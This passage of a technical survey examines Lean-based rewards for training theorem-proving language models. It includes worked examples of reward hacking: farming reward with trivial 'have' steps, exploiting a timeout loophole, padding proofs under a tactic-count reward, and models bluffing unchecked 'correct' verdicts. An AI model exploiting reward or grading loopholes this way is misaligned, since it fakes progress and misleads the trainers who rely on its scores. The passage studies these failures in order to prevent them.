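For those problems, Mathlib has predicates that assert existence and value together. `HasSum f s` means that the sum of f converges to s, and `HasDerivAt f a x` means that f has derivative a at x. The absolute value function satisfies `deriv f 0 = 0` but not `HasDerivAt f 0 0`. Isabelle uses the same kind of relation for limits. The predicates are a little more awkward in proofs, but a statement needs to be written only once.

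In the Goldbach example, `(p : ℤ) + q - n = 0` is exact because it converts the numbers to integers before subtracting. Converting the result of a natural-number subtraction is too late, because any negative difference has already become 0. *Hilbert* (2025), which describes a prover that splits theorems into subgoals, instructs its model to avoid subtracting or dividing natural numbers in the subgoals unless the theorem requires it. This helps prevent false subgoals, but it can't correct a theorem that was misstated from the start.

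Software can flag risky expressions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' programs produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Some warnings are false alarms, for example where a variable's type already restricts it to positive numbers. A language model can remove many of these, and on ProverBench it cut the warnings from 427 to 277 without losing any confirmed problem.

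Language models can also look for junk values. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), on ByteDance's prover, includes a prompt with a list of Lean's conventions, which a model uses to judge whether a formal statement is correct and provable. One possible verdict is "Junk Value Failure", for theorems that hold in ordinary mathematics but fail in Lean. The model judges the formal statement as an independent proposition, so the prompt is suited to finding false statements. The faulty version of Problem 480 would presumably pass, because it is provable.

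Tests on special cases can catch that kind of mistake. Under an early definition in the Formal Conjectures repository, a group had polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the identity was at most C·nᵈ for every natural number n. At n = 0, the count is 1 (the identity), while C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. The definition therefore forced d = 0, which makes the bound a constant, so only finite groups qualified. Gromov's theorem, a deep result about the structure of infinite groups with polynomial growth, would have become trivial. A test lemma stating that the integers under addition have polynomial growth would have exposed the error, because nobody could have proved it.

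A reviewer can also deliberately look for loopholes in a statement. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) describes a benchmark of 200 research problems. For each problem, one AI reviewer compared the Lean statement with its source, clause by clause, and another tried to prove or refute the statement by exploiting loopholes in the formalization. After repairs to 22 statements, neither reviewer found a fault that had to be fixed, though they noted minor problems in 61. The second reviewer's task is most like reinforcement learning, because the reviewer looks for loopholes that the trained policy would otherwise find.

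The finished proof can also reveal a shortcut. Lean's proof terms record which library theorems they use, and Mathlib has named theorems for many of its junk values, such as `div_zero` for division by zero. A trainer could set aside any rewarded proof that cites one and have someone read the statement. This check would flag many legitimate proofs, because Lean's automatic simplifier often uses `div_zero`. It would also miss the Goldbach example, where `omega` handles truncated subtraction by itself.

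## Lean as a step-by-step grader: rewards finer than pass or fail

Even with a sound checker and a correct formal statement, GRPO learns nothing from a pass/fail reward when every attempt in a group fails. If attempts succeed independently, the chance that a group contains at least one success is:

| Pass rate of a single attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
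| 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% |

Trainers usually respond by leaving out the hardest theorems. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) made eight attempts at each candidate statement and kept only those with one to four successes. This left 3,800 statements for one 7-billion-parameter prover and 1,700 for a stronger one. They warn that training helps strong provers less because few problems challenge such a prover and are still within its reach.

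Lean's output shows not only whether a proof passes but also which tactic failed and which goals remained at each step. Several teams have tried to use this information to compute rewards.

### Scoring each tactic

The most direct test comes from Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, who trained two 7-billion-parameter provers with a score for every tactic. Lean parses each proof into a syntax tree. The trainer's program collects the tactics from the tree, sorts them into the order in which the model wrote them, and matches them with Lean's error messages. It then gives each tactic a score φ:

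- 1 for every tactic in a proof that passes
- −0.05 for each tactic before the first error in a failed proof
- −0.10 for the tactic with the first error and for everything after it

Extending the error to all later tactics is called first-error propagation. Lean often continues past an error, so later tactics may have no errors of their own. Kim and Yun count them as wrong anyway, because the model wrote them as the continuation of a broken proof. Here is a short example:

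```
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ∧ 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  constructor    -- splits the claim in two: no error
  · linarith     -- error: handles only linear arithmetic
  · norm_num     -- no error, and proves 2 + 2 = 4
```

The scores are −0.05, −0.10 and −0.10. The last tactic gets the full penalty even though it correctly proves its half of the claim, which doesn't depend on the other half.

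These scores enter GRPO through the advantage. For token t of attempt i, it becomes

A_{i,t} = (g_i − mean(g)) / std(g) + [t starts a tactic] · (φ_{i,t} − mean(g))

where g_i is 1 if the proof passes and 0 otherwise, φ_{i,t} is the score of the tactic that contains the token, and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The second applies only to the first token of each tactic, which usually belongs to its name (`intro`, `apply`, `have`) and largely determines what the tactic does. The sum replaces A in GRPO's clipped objective, min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28)·A), and a separate penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

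With groups of four, the size Kim and Yun used, the example gets these advantages:

| Token | No attempt passes | One other attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| First token of `constructor` | −0.05 | −0.88 |
| First token of `linarith` | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| First token of `norm_num` | −0.10 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in this proof | 0 | −0.58 |
| First token of a tactic in the passing proof | | +2.48 |
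| Any other token in the passing proof | | +1.73 |

The policy now gets a weak negative signal from a theorem that no attempt solves. Training discourages `constructor` half as strongly as `linarith`. If another attempt passes, the method penalizes the valid first step more heavily than a pass/fail reward would, at −0.88 instead of −0.58. The method therefore still discourages good steps in failed proofs, though less than bad ones.

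### A gain of three problems

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 examples, which took under a day on four GPUs. They started from two models. One was STP, a prover trained partly on its own conjectures, and the other was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with some extra training on STP's proofs.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts | Before RL | Pass/fail | With tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
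| STP, miniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Tactic scores beat pass/fail in seven of the eight rows and tied in the other. The largest lead is 1.4 points, or about three of miniF2F's 244 test problems, and the reported standard deviations are as large as one point. The consistency across rows is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the size of the leads.

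The effect may not come from knowing where a proof broke. In another run, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same −0.10, regardless of where the error was. The STP model did about as well on miniF2F, with 57.7% at 32 attempts and 58.7% at 64. On ProofNet it scored about one percentage point lower, a difference of two problems.

The gain may come mostly from the successful proofs, where the second term puts extra weight on tactic names. When Kim and Yun spread the tactic score over all of a tactic's tokens, the miniF2F results were 56.3% and 57.8%, close to those for pass/fail. A run that added the extra weight only in successful proofs would help test this.

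Lean can also accept a tactic that does not help the proof. On a problem from the 2019 IMO about a function satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)), the trained model wrote out the equation for nine pairs of numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, which handles only linear arithmetic. The call failed. The lines before it got the lighter penalty because Lean had accepted them, although they did not advance the proof.

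The verdict on a single step is also less trustworthy than the verdict on a finished proof. A failed proof has no complete term for the kernel to check, so the step scores depend on the elaborator, which Lean's design treats as untrusted. A trainer who checks only for errors would count a step that uses `sorry` as valid. Kim and Yun used a pre-release of Lean 4.9.0, the version in which DeepSeek's prover hid gaps with `apply?`.

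Their settings also contain a small loophole. When an attempt exceeds Lean's 15-second limit, its tactics score 0 instead of the −0.05 or −0.10 they would get in an ordinary failure. On a theorem it can't prove, the policy would therefore score highest by writing an attempt slow enough to time out.

### Grading the proofs that pass

Ji and colleagues tried three finer rewards with a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. They added each one to the reward for a passing proof, and a failed proof got the same reward whatever it contained. The results are for miniF2F with 32 attempts:

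| Reward | What it adds for a passing proof | Solved | Change in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | nothing | 68.4% | |
| Tactic count | the number of tactics | 69.2% | +2 |
| Automation level | average "power" of the tactics, high for tools such as `ring` | 68.0% | −1 |
| Goal reduction | max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before) for a tactic | 67.2% | −3 |

These rewards only rank successful proofs, so they can't help with a theorem when every attempt fails. The differences in results are also small enough to be due to chance. Tactic count was the only extra reward that seemed to help, and it may have encouraged padding. Ji and colleagues describe fewer tactics as a sign of streamlined reasoning, but their printed formula adds the raw count to the reward, so longer proofs would earn more if their code follows the formula.

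Giving the model Lean's error messages as text to read worked better. The model writes a proof, reads the errors and revises the proof, and the reward remains pass/fail. This raised the miniF2F score to 68.4%, against 65.5% for reinforcement learning without the messages. However, the model's first drafts solved only 64.7%, so the advantage comes entirely from the revision, which takes extra computing.

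Proof length makes more sense as a reward when the task is to shorten a proof that already exists. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, gave their model a valid proof x and rewarded a new proof y with

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

if Lean accepted y and it was no longer than x, and with 0 otherwise. Cutting a 100-token proof to 40 tokens earns 0.6. For a Putnam problem about the difference between 22/7 and π, the finished system reduced a proof from 1,097 tokens to 76.

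Gu and colleagues compared this reinforcement learning method with expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its best shortened proofs. When the model had one try at each miniF2F proof, reinforcement learning shortened the proofs by 63.6% on average, and expert iteration by 49.0%. With 32 tries, expert iteration was slightly ahead, at 72.3% against 70.9%, because reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts more alike.

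A model fine-tuned on shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one fine-tuned on the originals. But the shortest proof isn't always the fastest to check. Some of the shortened proofs replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to try every case, and took much longer to check. When Gu and colleagues selected proofs by Lean's measure of computing effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared.

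### Credit for lemmas when the theorem fails

A policy that can't prove a theorem may still prove useful lemmas along the way. In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) reward this partial progress in Isabelle. Their model can state new lemmas in the middle of a proof and prove them separately, so a complete proof forms a tree with the theorem at the root. Every lemma with a complete proof earns a reward of 1, even if the proof of the theorem above it fails.

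In one example, the theorem gives the size of a set after inserting an element x. The model proposed one lemma for the case where x is already in the set and another for the case where it isn't, then combined them in a single line. In another example, the model tried to prove that the shortest path from a point to itself has length 0. It proposed and proved a lemma that the shortest path between two points is no longer than any other path between them. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes, but the lemma still became a training example.

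This reward needs protection against worthless lemmas. Dong and colleagues discard an attempt if a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem, and they remove a lemma if the proof works without it. They also scale the training weight of a proof that relies on lemmas:

weight = γ^h · V(l₁) · V(l₂) · …

Here h is the length of the proof, γ is slightly below 1, and V(l) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the policy can prove lemma l. A proof that relies on a false lemma should therefore count for almost nothing. LongCat-Flash-Prover's training lacked this protection because Meituan kept any sketch that compiled.

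The filters still let through lemmas that merely reworded ones in the training data. Of the lemmas proved during training, 37.7% were not in the original dataset.

| Training | Isabelle archive | Newer archive files | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Then pass/fail reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Imitation, with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
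| Then reinforcement learning with lemma rewards | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

On the main test set, lemma rewards added 4.7 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning made its starting model slightly worse. Part of the 4.7-point gain only recovers what the model lost when it learned to propose lemmas. The lemma model beats the best model that never proposed lemmas by 2.1 points on the main test set and 0.1 on newer files, but it scores lower on miniF2F.

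### Ten trivial facts

The filters were necessary because a policy can farm a reward for partial work, which means collecting it over and over without getting closer to the goal. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every goal the policy closes, and sets it Goldbach's conjecture:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (he : Even n) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  have h1 : 1 = 1 := by rfl    -- opens a new goal and closes it
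  have h2 : 2 = 2 := by rfl    -- and again
  -- ... and so on up to h10, with the conjecture still open
```

Each `have` introduces a fact that the policy must prove, and `rfl` proves it immediately. The attempt earns 10 without proving anything about prime numbers. If the other seven attempts in a group of eight earn 0, GRPO gives this one an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give the only real proof in a group of eight under pass/fail rewards.

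A bonus for finishing the proof doesn't solve the problem. With a bonus of 5, a proof without padding that closes three goals earns 8, which is still less than the 10 earned by padding. If the bonus is larger, the policy can prove more trivial facts to make up the difference, and it can also add them to a finished proof.

### Why the change in a potential can't be farmed this way

The trainer can prevent this by charging for every goal that a tactic opens. Let the potential Φ(s) of a proof state s be minus the number of open goals, and let the reward for each step be the change in potential:

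r_t = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Over an attempt with N steps, the rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the start and the end matter. The ten facts now earn nothing:

| Step | Open goals afterwards | +1 per closed goal | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
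| State 1 = 1 as a new fact | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Prove it | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| State and prove nine more | 1 | +9 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A complete proof always earns 1, because it starts with one open goal and ends with none. An unfinished attempt has at least one goal left, so it earns at most 0.

The argument works for any potential that depends only on the proof state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding a reward based on such a potential leaves the best policies unchanged. In proof training, their result requires every attempt to end at the same potential, say 0, whether it succeeded or failed.

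That condition keeps the reward safe, but a policy that fails every attempt at a theorem learns no more from this reward than from pass/fail. If every attempt starts and ends at the same potentials, every attempt gets the same extra total, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean.

The trainer could instead let the number of goals left at the end affect the total, but that number is a poor measure of progress. An attempt that splits a goal into three and proves two of them earns −2 + 2 = 0, the same as an attempt that does nothing, and if it proves only one, it earns −1. The policy would learn to avoid splitting goals on hard theorems, where splitting is often the best approach.

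A better potential is the probability V(s) that the policy will finish the proof from state s. Proving two goals out of three would usually raise it, and the change in V at each step measures how much that step helped. Kim and Yun present their tactic scores as a rough version of this idea, though they don't estimate V and claim no guarantee. The 1999 result doesn't cover their scores either, because a tactic's score depends on whether the rest of the proof succeeds, not just on the states before and after the tactic.

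Even a perfect V doesn't fully solve the original problem. If the policy has no chance of proving a theorem, V is 0 at every state it can reach, so no step changes V. An estimate learned from other theorems might give a higher value to a promising state, but then the reward depends on a model's prediction, which is less reliable than Lean's verdict.

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained a prover on something close to the change in open goals. They passed the change x through a function that is always positive, 2·ln(1 + e^{x/2}), and gave invalid tactics 0:

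| Tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Closes one goal | 1.95 |
| Leaves the number of goals unchanged | 1.39 |
| Splits one goal into two | 0.95 |
| Invalid | 0 |

For the theorem `test` from the first section, p ∧ q ∧ p, the useful first step `apply And.intro` would earn 0.95, while `show p ∧ q ∧ p`, which only restates the goal, would earn 1.39. If training added up these rewards over a whole attempt, the policy could keep earning reward by restating the goal. Rajaee and colleagues avoid this by scoring single tactics at states taken from human proofs, so the policy cannot repeat a step.

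The model got much better at writing valid tactics but barely better at proving theorems. The valid share of its top eight suggestions rose from 40.8% to 51.0%, while the share of theorems it proved rose from 52.8% to 53.2%. In an earlier experiment that taught the model only to prefer valid tactics to invalid ones, the valid share rose to 44.8% and the share of theorems proved fell to about 51%.

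### New proof states, new conjectures and counterexamples

A trainer can also reward a prover for reaching new proof states. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 uses such a reward during proof search, without changing the model's weights. A branch of the search tree receives a reward of 1 whenever an attempt adds a new proof state to the tree. With 102,400 attempts per problem, the prover solved 60.2% of miniF2F without tree search, 61.1% with tree search alone and 62.7% with tree search and the reward.

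A training reward for reaching new proof states would be easy to exploit, because every trivial `have` adds a fact and so creates a new state. When the same reward is used only to guide a search, exploiting it can only waste attempts, because Lean still has to accept the final proof.

Self-play provers such as STP deal with the shortage of suitable problems by writing their own. One part proposes conjectures and another, the prover, tries to prove them. The most useful conjectures are the ones the prover solves some of the time. If a fraction s of its attempts at a conjecture succeed, a simple reward for that conjecture is s(1 − s), which is 0 when the prover always succeeds or always fails and highest when it succeeds half the time.

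This reward can also be exploited, because a difficult conjecture isn't necessarily a valuable one. A long, pointless calculation can have a pass rate of one half, and a proof shows only that a conjecture is true. STP still performed well for its size and time. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, it solved 57.7% of miniF2F with 128 attempts, compared with 51.6% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after pass/fail training. The two models had different training data, so self-play may not explain the whole difference.

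Some statements cannot be proved because they are false. For these, a trainer can reward a counterexample that Lean has checked, as AlphaProof's training on disproofs does. It is dangerous to also reward an answer that nothing checks, such as "I found no counterexample".

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this choice outside Lean. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward of r if a test confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check. When the function is buggy, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p·r on average, so bluffing by answering "correct" earns more whenever b is greater than p·r.

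Their experiments largely matched this calculation. The model never ended up bluffing nearly all the time in runs with p·r/b above 1. In some runs slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing took over. Rewarding counterexamples too heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

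On hard Lean statements, p can be tiny. If the policy finds a valid counterexample in 2% of its attempts, r would have to be more than 50 times b. It is simpler to reward only checked answers, which is possible in Lean because both proofs and disproofs can earn a reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this in a small logic language where both answers have checkable evidence, and the models stayed at least 90% honest.

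### Which finer rewards beat pass/fail

Kim and Yun's comparison comes closest to equal compute. Both of their runs used the same training examples, the same number of attempts and the same calls to Lean, and scoring the tactics added almost no work. Tactic scores did slightly better, but the small groups probably helped them. At a pass rate of 10%, pass/fail rewards give no signal for 66% of groups of four attempts, but for only 3% of groups of 32. Larger groups take more compute, but they also reduce the lack of signal that tactic scores are meant to fix.

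Lemma rewards beat pass/fail reinforcement learning by the most, 3.1 points on the main Isabelle test set, but the comparison didn't use equal compute because one attempt with lemmas can include several separate proofs. The rewards for automation and goal reduction did worse than pass/fail in otherwise identical runs, and the reward for tactic count solved only two more problems, too few to show a clear improvement. DeepSeek's reward for new states beat plain sampling with the same number of attempts, but only as a search method. Rajaee and colleagues ran no pass/fail training for comparison, and Gu and colleagues rewarded a different task.

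The gains that Dong and colleagues report came mainly from theorems whose human proofs used at most two levels of lemmas. On harder theorems, the models did poorly with or without the lemma reward. None of this evidence shows that finer rewards help most where pass/fail rewards don't work at all.

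## The Navier-Stokes formalization: checking arguments written in ordinary language

In almost every system described so far, the model earned its reward for a proof in a formal language. But people and language models do most of their mathematics in ordinary language. To grade that reasoning with Lean, a trainer has to translate it first, so the reward depends on the translator as much as on the kernel.

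The most prominent translation of this kind is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The theorem is that a smooth flow under a smooth force can blow up, meaning it stops being smooth after a finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean. OpenAI released the 166-page manuscript and the Lean proof together on 8 September 2026, and Cook (2026) drew attention to the Lean proof in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof differs in places from the manuscript's argument, although readers could easily assume that the two are the same.

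### A wrong proof that came out right

The smallest example pairs a true theorem with a deliberately bad proof. The theorem is that if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof contains two errors. It factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. It also relies on both factors being nonnegative for x ≥ −1, but x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

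They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A proof along these lines can be very short:

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]                                        -- use the correct factors
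  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)  -- both are nonnegative
```

Lean correctly accepts this, but a grader that scored the written argument by Lean's acceptance would give it full marks despite its two errors.

ChatGPT also replaced an argument that was correct. The theorem was that if A is a symmetric real matrix, the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes basis to make A diagonal and then adds up the squares of the diagonal entries. ChatGPT's Lean proof keeps the original basis and writes the trace as the sum of all the products a_ij·a_ji, which are squares because A is symmetric.

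Bastounis and colleagues attribute both results to how this kind of translation works. The AI drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, Lean checks the draft, and the AI revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof's argument with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful draft will never compile, so the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof.

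### Four extra derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's manuscript concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, here a square with its opposite edges joined. F is a given smooth function whose average is zero, and N is the derivative in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

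The difference comes from a sum over frequencies. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). To solve the equation, they divide each wave's coefficient by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be as small as roughly 1/|k|, so this step can cost a factor of |k|. Each derivative of φ costs another factor of |k|, while each derivative of F with a known bound gains one. The table shows the resulting power of |k|:

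| | Manuscript | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of F | −(m + 4) | −(m + 5) |
| After solving for φ | −(m + 3) | −(m + 4) |
| After taking m derivatives of φ | −3 | −4 |

In two dimensions, the sum converges if the final power is below −2. Three extra derivatives would give exactly −2, so the sum would diverge, but four are enough. The manuscript's short argument for its stronger bound therefore looks sound. The Lean version is weaker, but F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as needed.

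Another, larger mismatch is in the proof that two solutions must agree, where the manuscript and the Lean proof use different arguments. Both bound a term that involves the pressure near the edge of a large ball. The manuscript's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The manuscript cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity, while the Lean proof needs only an easier fact about them. The AI probably changed the argument because it could not simply cite the hard theorem in Lean and would have had to prove it or find it in a library.

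Bastounis and colleagues say that checking such details by hand is delicate and highly time-consuming. But when they told GPT-6 Astra Ultra which lemma or bound worried them, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. Models may therefore help find mismatches, even though they also create them.

The authors accept that Lean has established the theorem, and they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. They argue that Lean's check of the theorem gives no assurance about the manuscript's intermediate arguments, which still need ordinary peer review. OpenAI described the Lean repository as containing formalizations of the manuscript's results, which is a weaker claim than having checked the manuscript's proofs. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified,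 but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

This matters a great deal to a trainer who wants to reward sound written reasoning, but not to one who rewards proofs of theorems, because the Lean proof is what that trainer wants.

### A theorem about the hardest texts

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. This holds even for a program that can decide whether any given program eventually stops (the halting problem).

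Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n it doesn't, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A careless translation still compiles, because Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set, which is another junk value. Then r is 1 and the identity becomes 4 = 4.

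To find out whether n exists, a program has to check one candidate after another. For each candidate, a search will find a solution if there is one, but it can't confirm that there is none. A solver for the halting problem would settle each candidate, but if every candidate has a solution, the program runs forever without showing that n doesn't exist. The paper proves that with nine or more unknowns, no cleverer method works for every polynomial. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit, which is why the paper describes faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem."

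The theorem matters less for graders than that phrase suggests. It rules out a translator that handles every possible text and always gives an answer. A grader can decline to answer, which leaves some good work unrewarded but approves nothing bad. The theorem also gives no error rate for ordinary texts, which rarely define numbers that may not exist. Provers face a similar limit, since no program can decide every mathematical statement, yet one prover solved all of PutnamBench.

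The example also depends on a debatable idea of faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues want the translator to refuse when n doesn't exist, but it could translate the hidden assumption along with the claim. Here B m means that the equation for m has no solution:

```
-- hides the assumption: if no m satisfies B, then n = 0
∀ n : ℕ, n = sInf {m | B m} →
  ∀ r : ℚ, r = 1 / (n + 1) → (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1

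-- states the assumption: false if no m satisfies B
∃ n : ℕ, IsLeast {m | B m} n ∧
  ∀ r : ℚ, r = 1 / (n + 1) → (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1
```

A translator can write the second version without knowing whether n exists. The prover must then settle this hard question, and if it can't, the text receives no reward.

Results on real texts are a better guide to practice, and they vary widely. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one book, it claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI models to check the translations. In a narrower field, Amazon reports over 99% soundness in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Its tool translates an organization's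 policies into logic, lets experts vet the result, then checks text against it.

### Choosing among finished answers

Researchers have mostly used formal checks of ordinary-language solutions to choose between answers, without changing the model that wrote them. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust*, had Google's Minerva models write 64 solutions to each problem. For every solution, a model made ten attempts to translate the problem and proposed answer into an Isabelle statement. Each attempt included a formal sketch of the solution, and Isabelle's automatic tools filled in the small steps. A solution counted as verified if any of its ten translations passed. The system then chose the most common verified answer, or the most common answer overall if it could verify none.

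On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this method beat plain majority voting by more than 12%. In one problem that majority voting got wrong, a herd of two-humped camels and one-humped dromedaries has 180 heads and 304 humps, and the question is how many of the animals are dromedaries. In Isabelle the problem becomes two equations that give the answer, 56. The method passes or fails whole solutions, so it has no translation rate for individual steps.

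Zhou and colleagues already knew that an unfaithful translation can make a wrong answer pass as correct. If a problem requires x to be positive and the translation omits this, the answer x = ±2 can pass when only x = 2 is correct. They discard statements with contradictory hypotheses and ask the model whether each remaining translation is faithful.

But if any one of ten translations is enough, a mistake has ten chances to pass. The model judge that saw up to 128 translations of each problem had the same weakness. Voting among the verified solutions limits the damage, because separate mistakes often lead to different answers. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection if every verified attempt earns its own reward.

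### Checking one step at a time

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translated individual steps into Lean. The steps, 43,652 in total, came from solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote to 500 competition problems. GPT-4o turned 30,809 of them into valid Lean statements, which is 70.6%, though the paper gives 72.2%. The rest presumably include failed translations and steps that needed no check, such as summaries of earlier work. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then proved 25,017 of the statements, or 81.2%.

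A proved step was weak evidence of a correct solution. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. Wrong solutions should contain some proved steps, because a solution can go wrong after many sound ones. Translation into Lean also adds noise, and a model judge rated 18.6% of the Lean statements as poor matches for the original steps.

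Requiring every step to pass would reject far too much. At 81.2% per step, ten independent steps would all pass only about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore give each step one of four labels: proved, not proved, not translated, or no check needed. A tiny neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score. Safe combines this score with one from a process reward model, which is a language model trained to grade reasoning steps. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems when each method picks one of five solutions:

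| Model that wrote the solutions | Single attempt | Process reward model | Formal checks | Both (Safe) | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 58.1% | 55.1% | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1% | 34.7% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8% | 49.7% | 48.2% | 52.4% | 62.6% |

Adding formal checks to the process reward model improves results by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Each step averaged about seven proof attempts, and Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model. They suggest that Safe could also provide the reward for reinforcement learning, but leave this to future work because of the computing it would require.

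### Training a grader on formal labels

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided translating ordinary-language steps by having models solve problems in formal languages. Either Isabelle or Z3, an automatic logic solver, then labelled each step as right or wrong. Suppose the premises are A → B, B → C and A. Inferring B from A → B and A is correct, but inferring C from B and A → B is wrong, even though C is true, because the step should cite B → C instead of A → B.

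They fine-tuned two small language models on 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and then had the models grade steps written in ordinary language. They tested the graders on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, by measuring how often each grader scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. The Llama grader improved from 67.4% to 77.3% and the Qwen grader from 75.9% to 85.8%. The gains were smaller when the graders picked the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama grader and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen grader.

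The labels are very reliable, but the grader that learns from them is still a language model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that this brings back the risk of gaming, which mechanical rewards were meant to remove.

### Sound steps lost, bad steps repaired

A reward based on translating each step can miss a sound step that the system fails to translate or prove, or credit a bad step that the translator has corrected.

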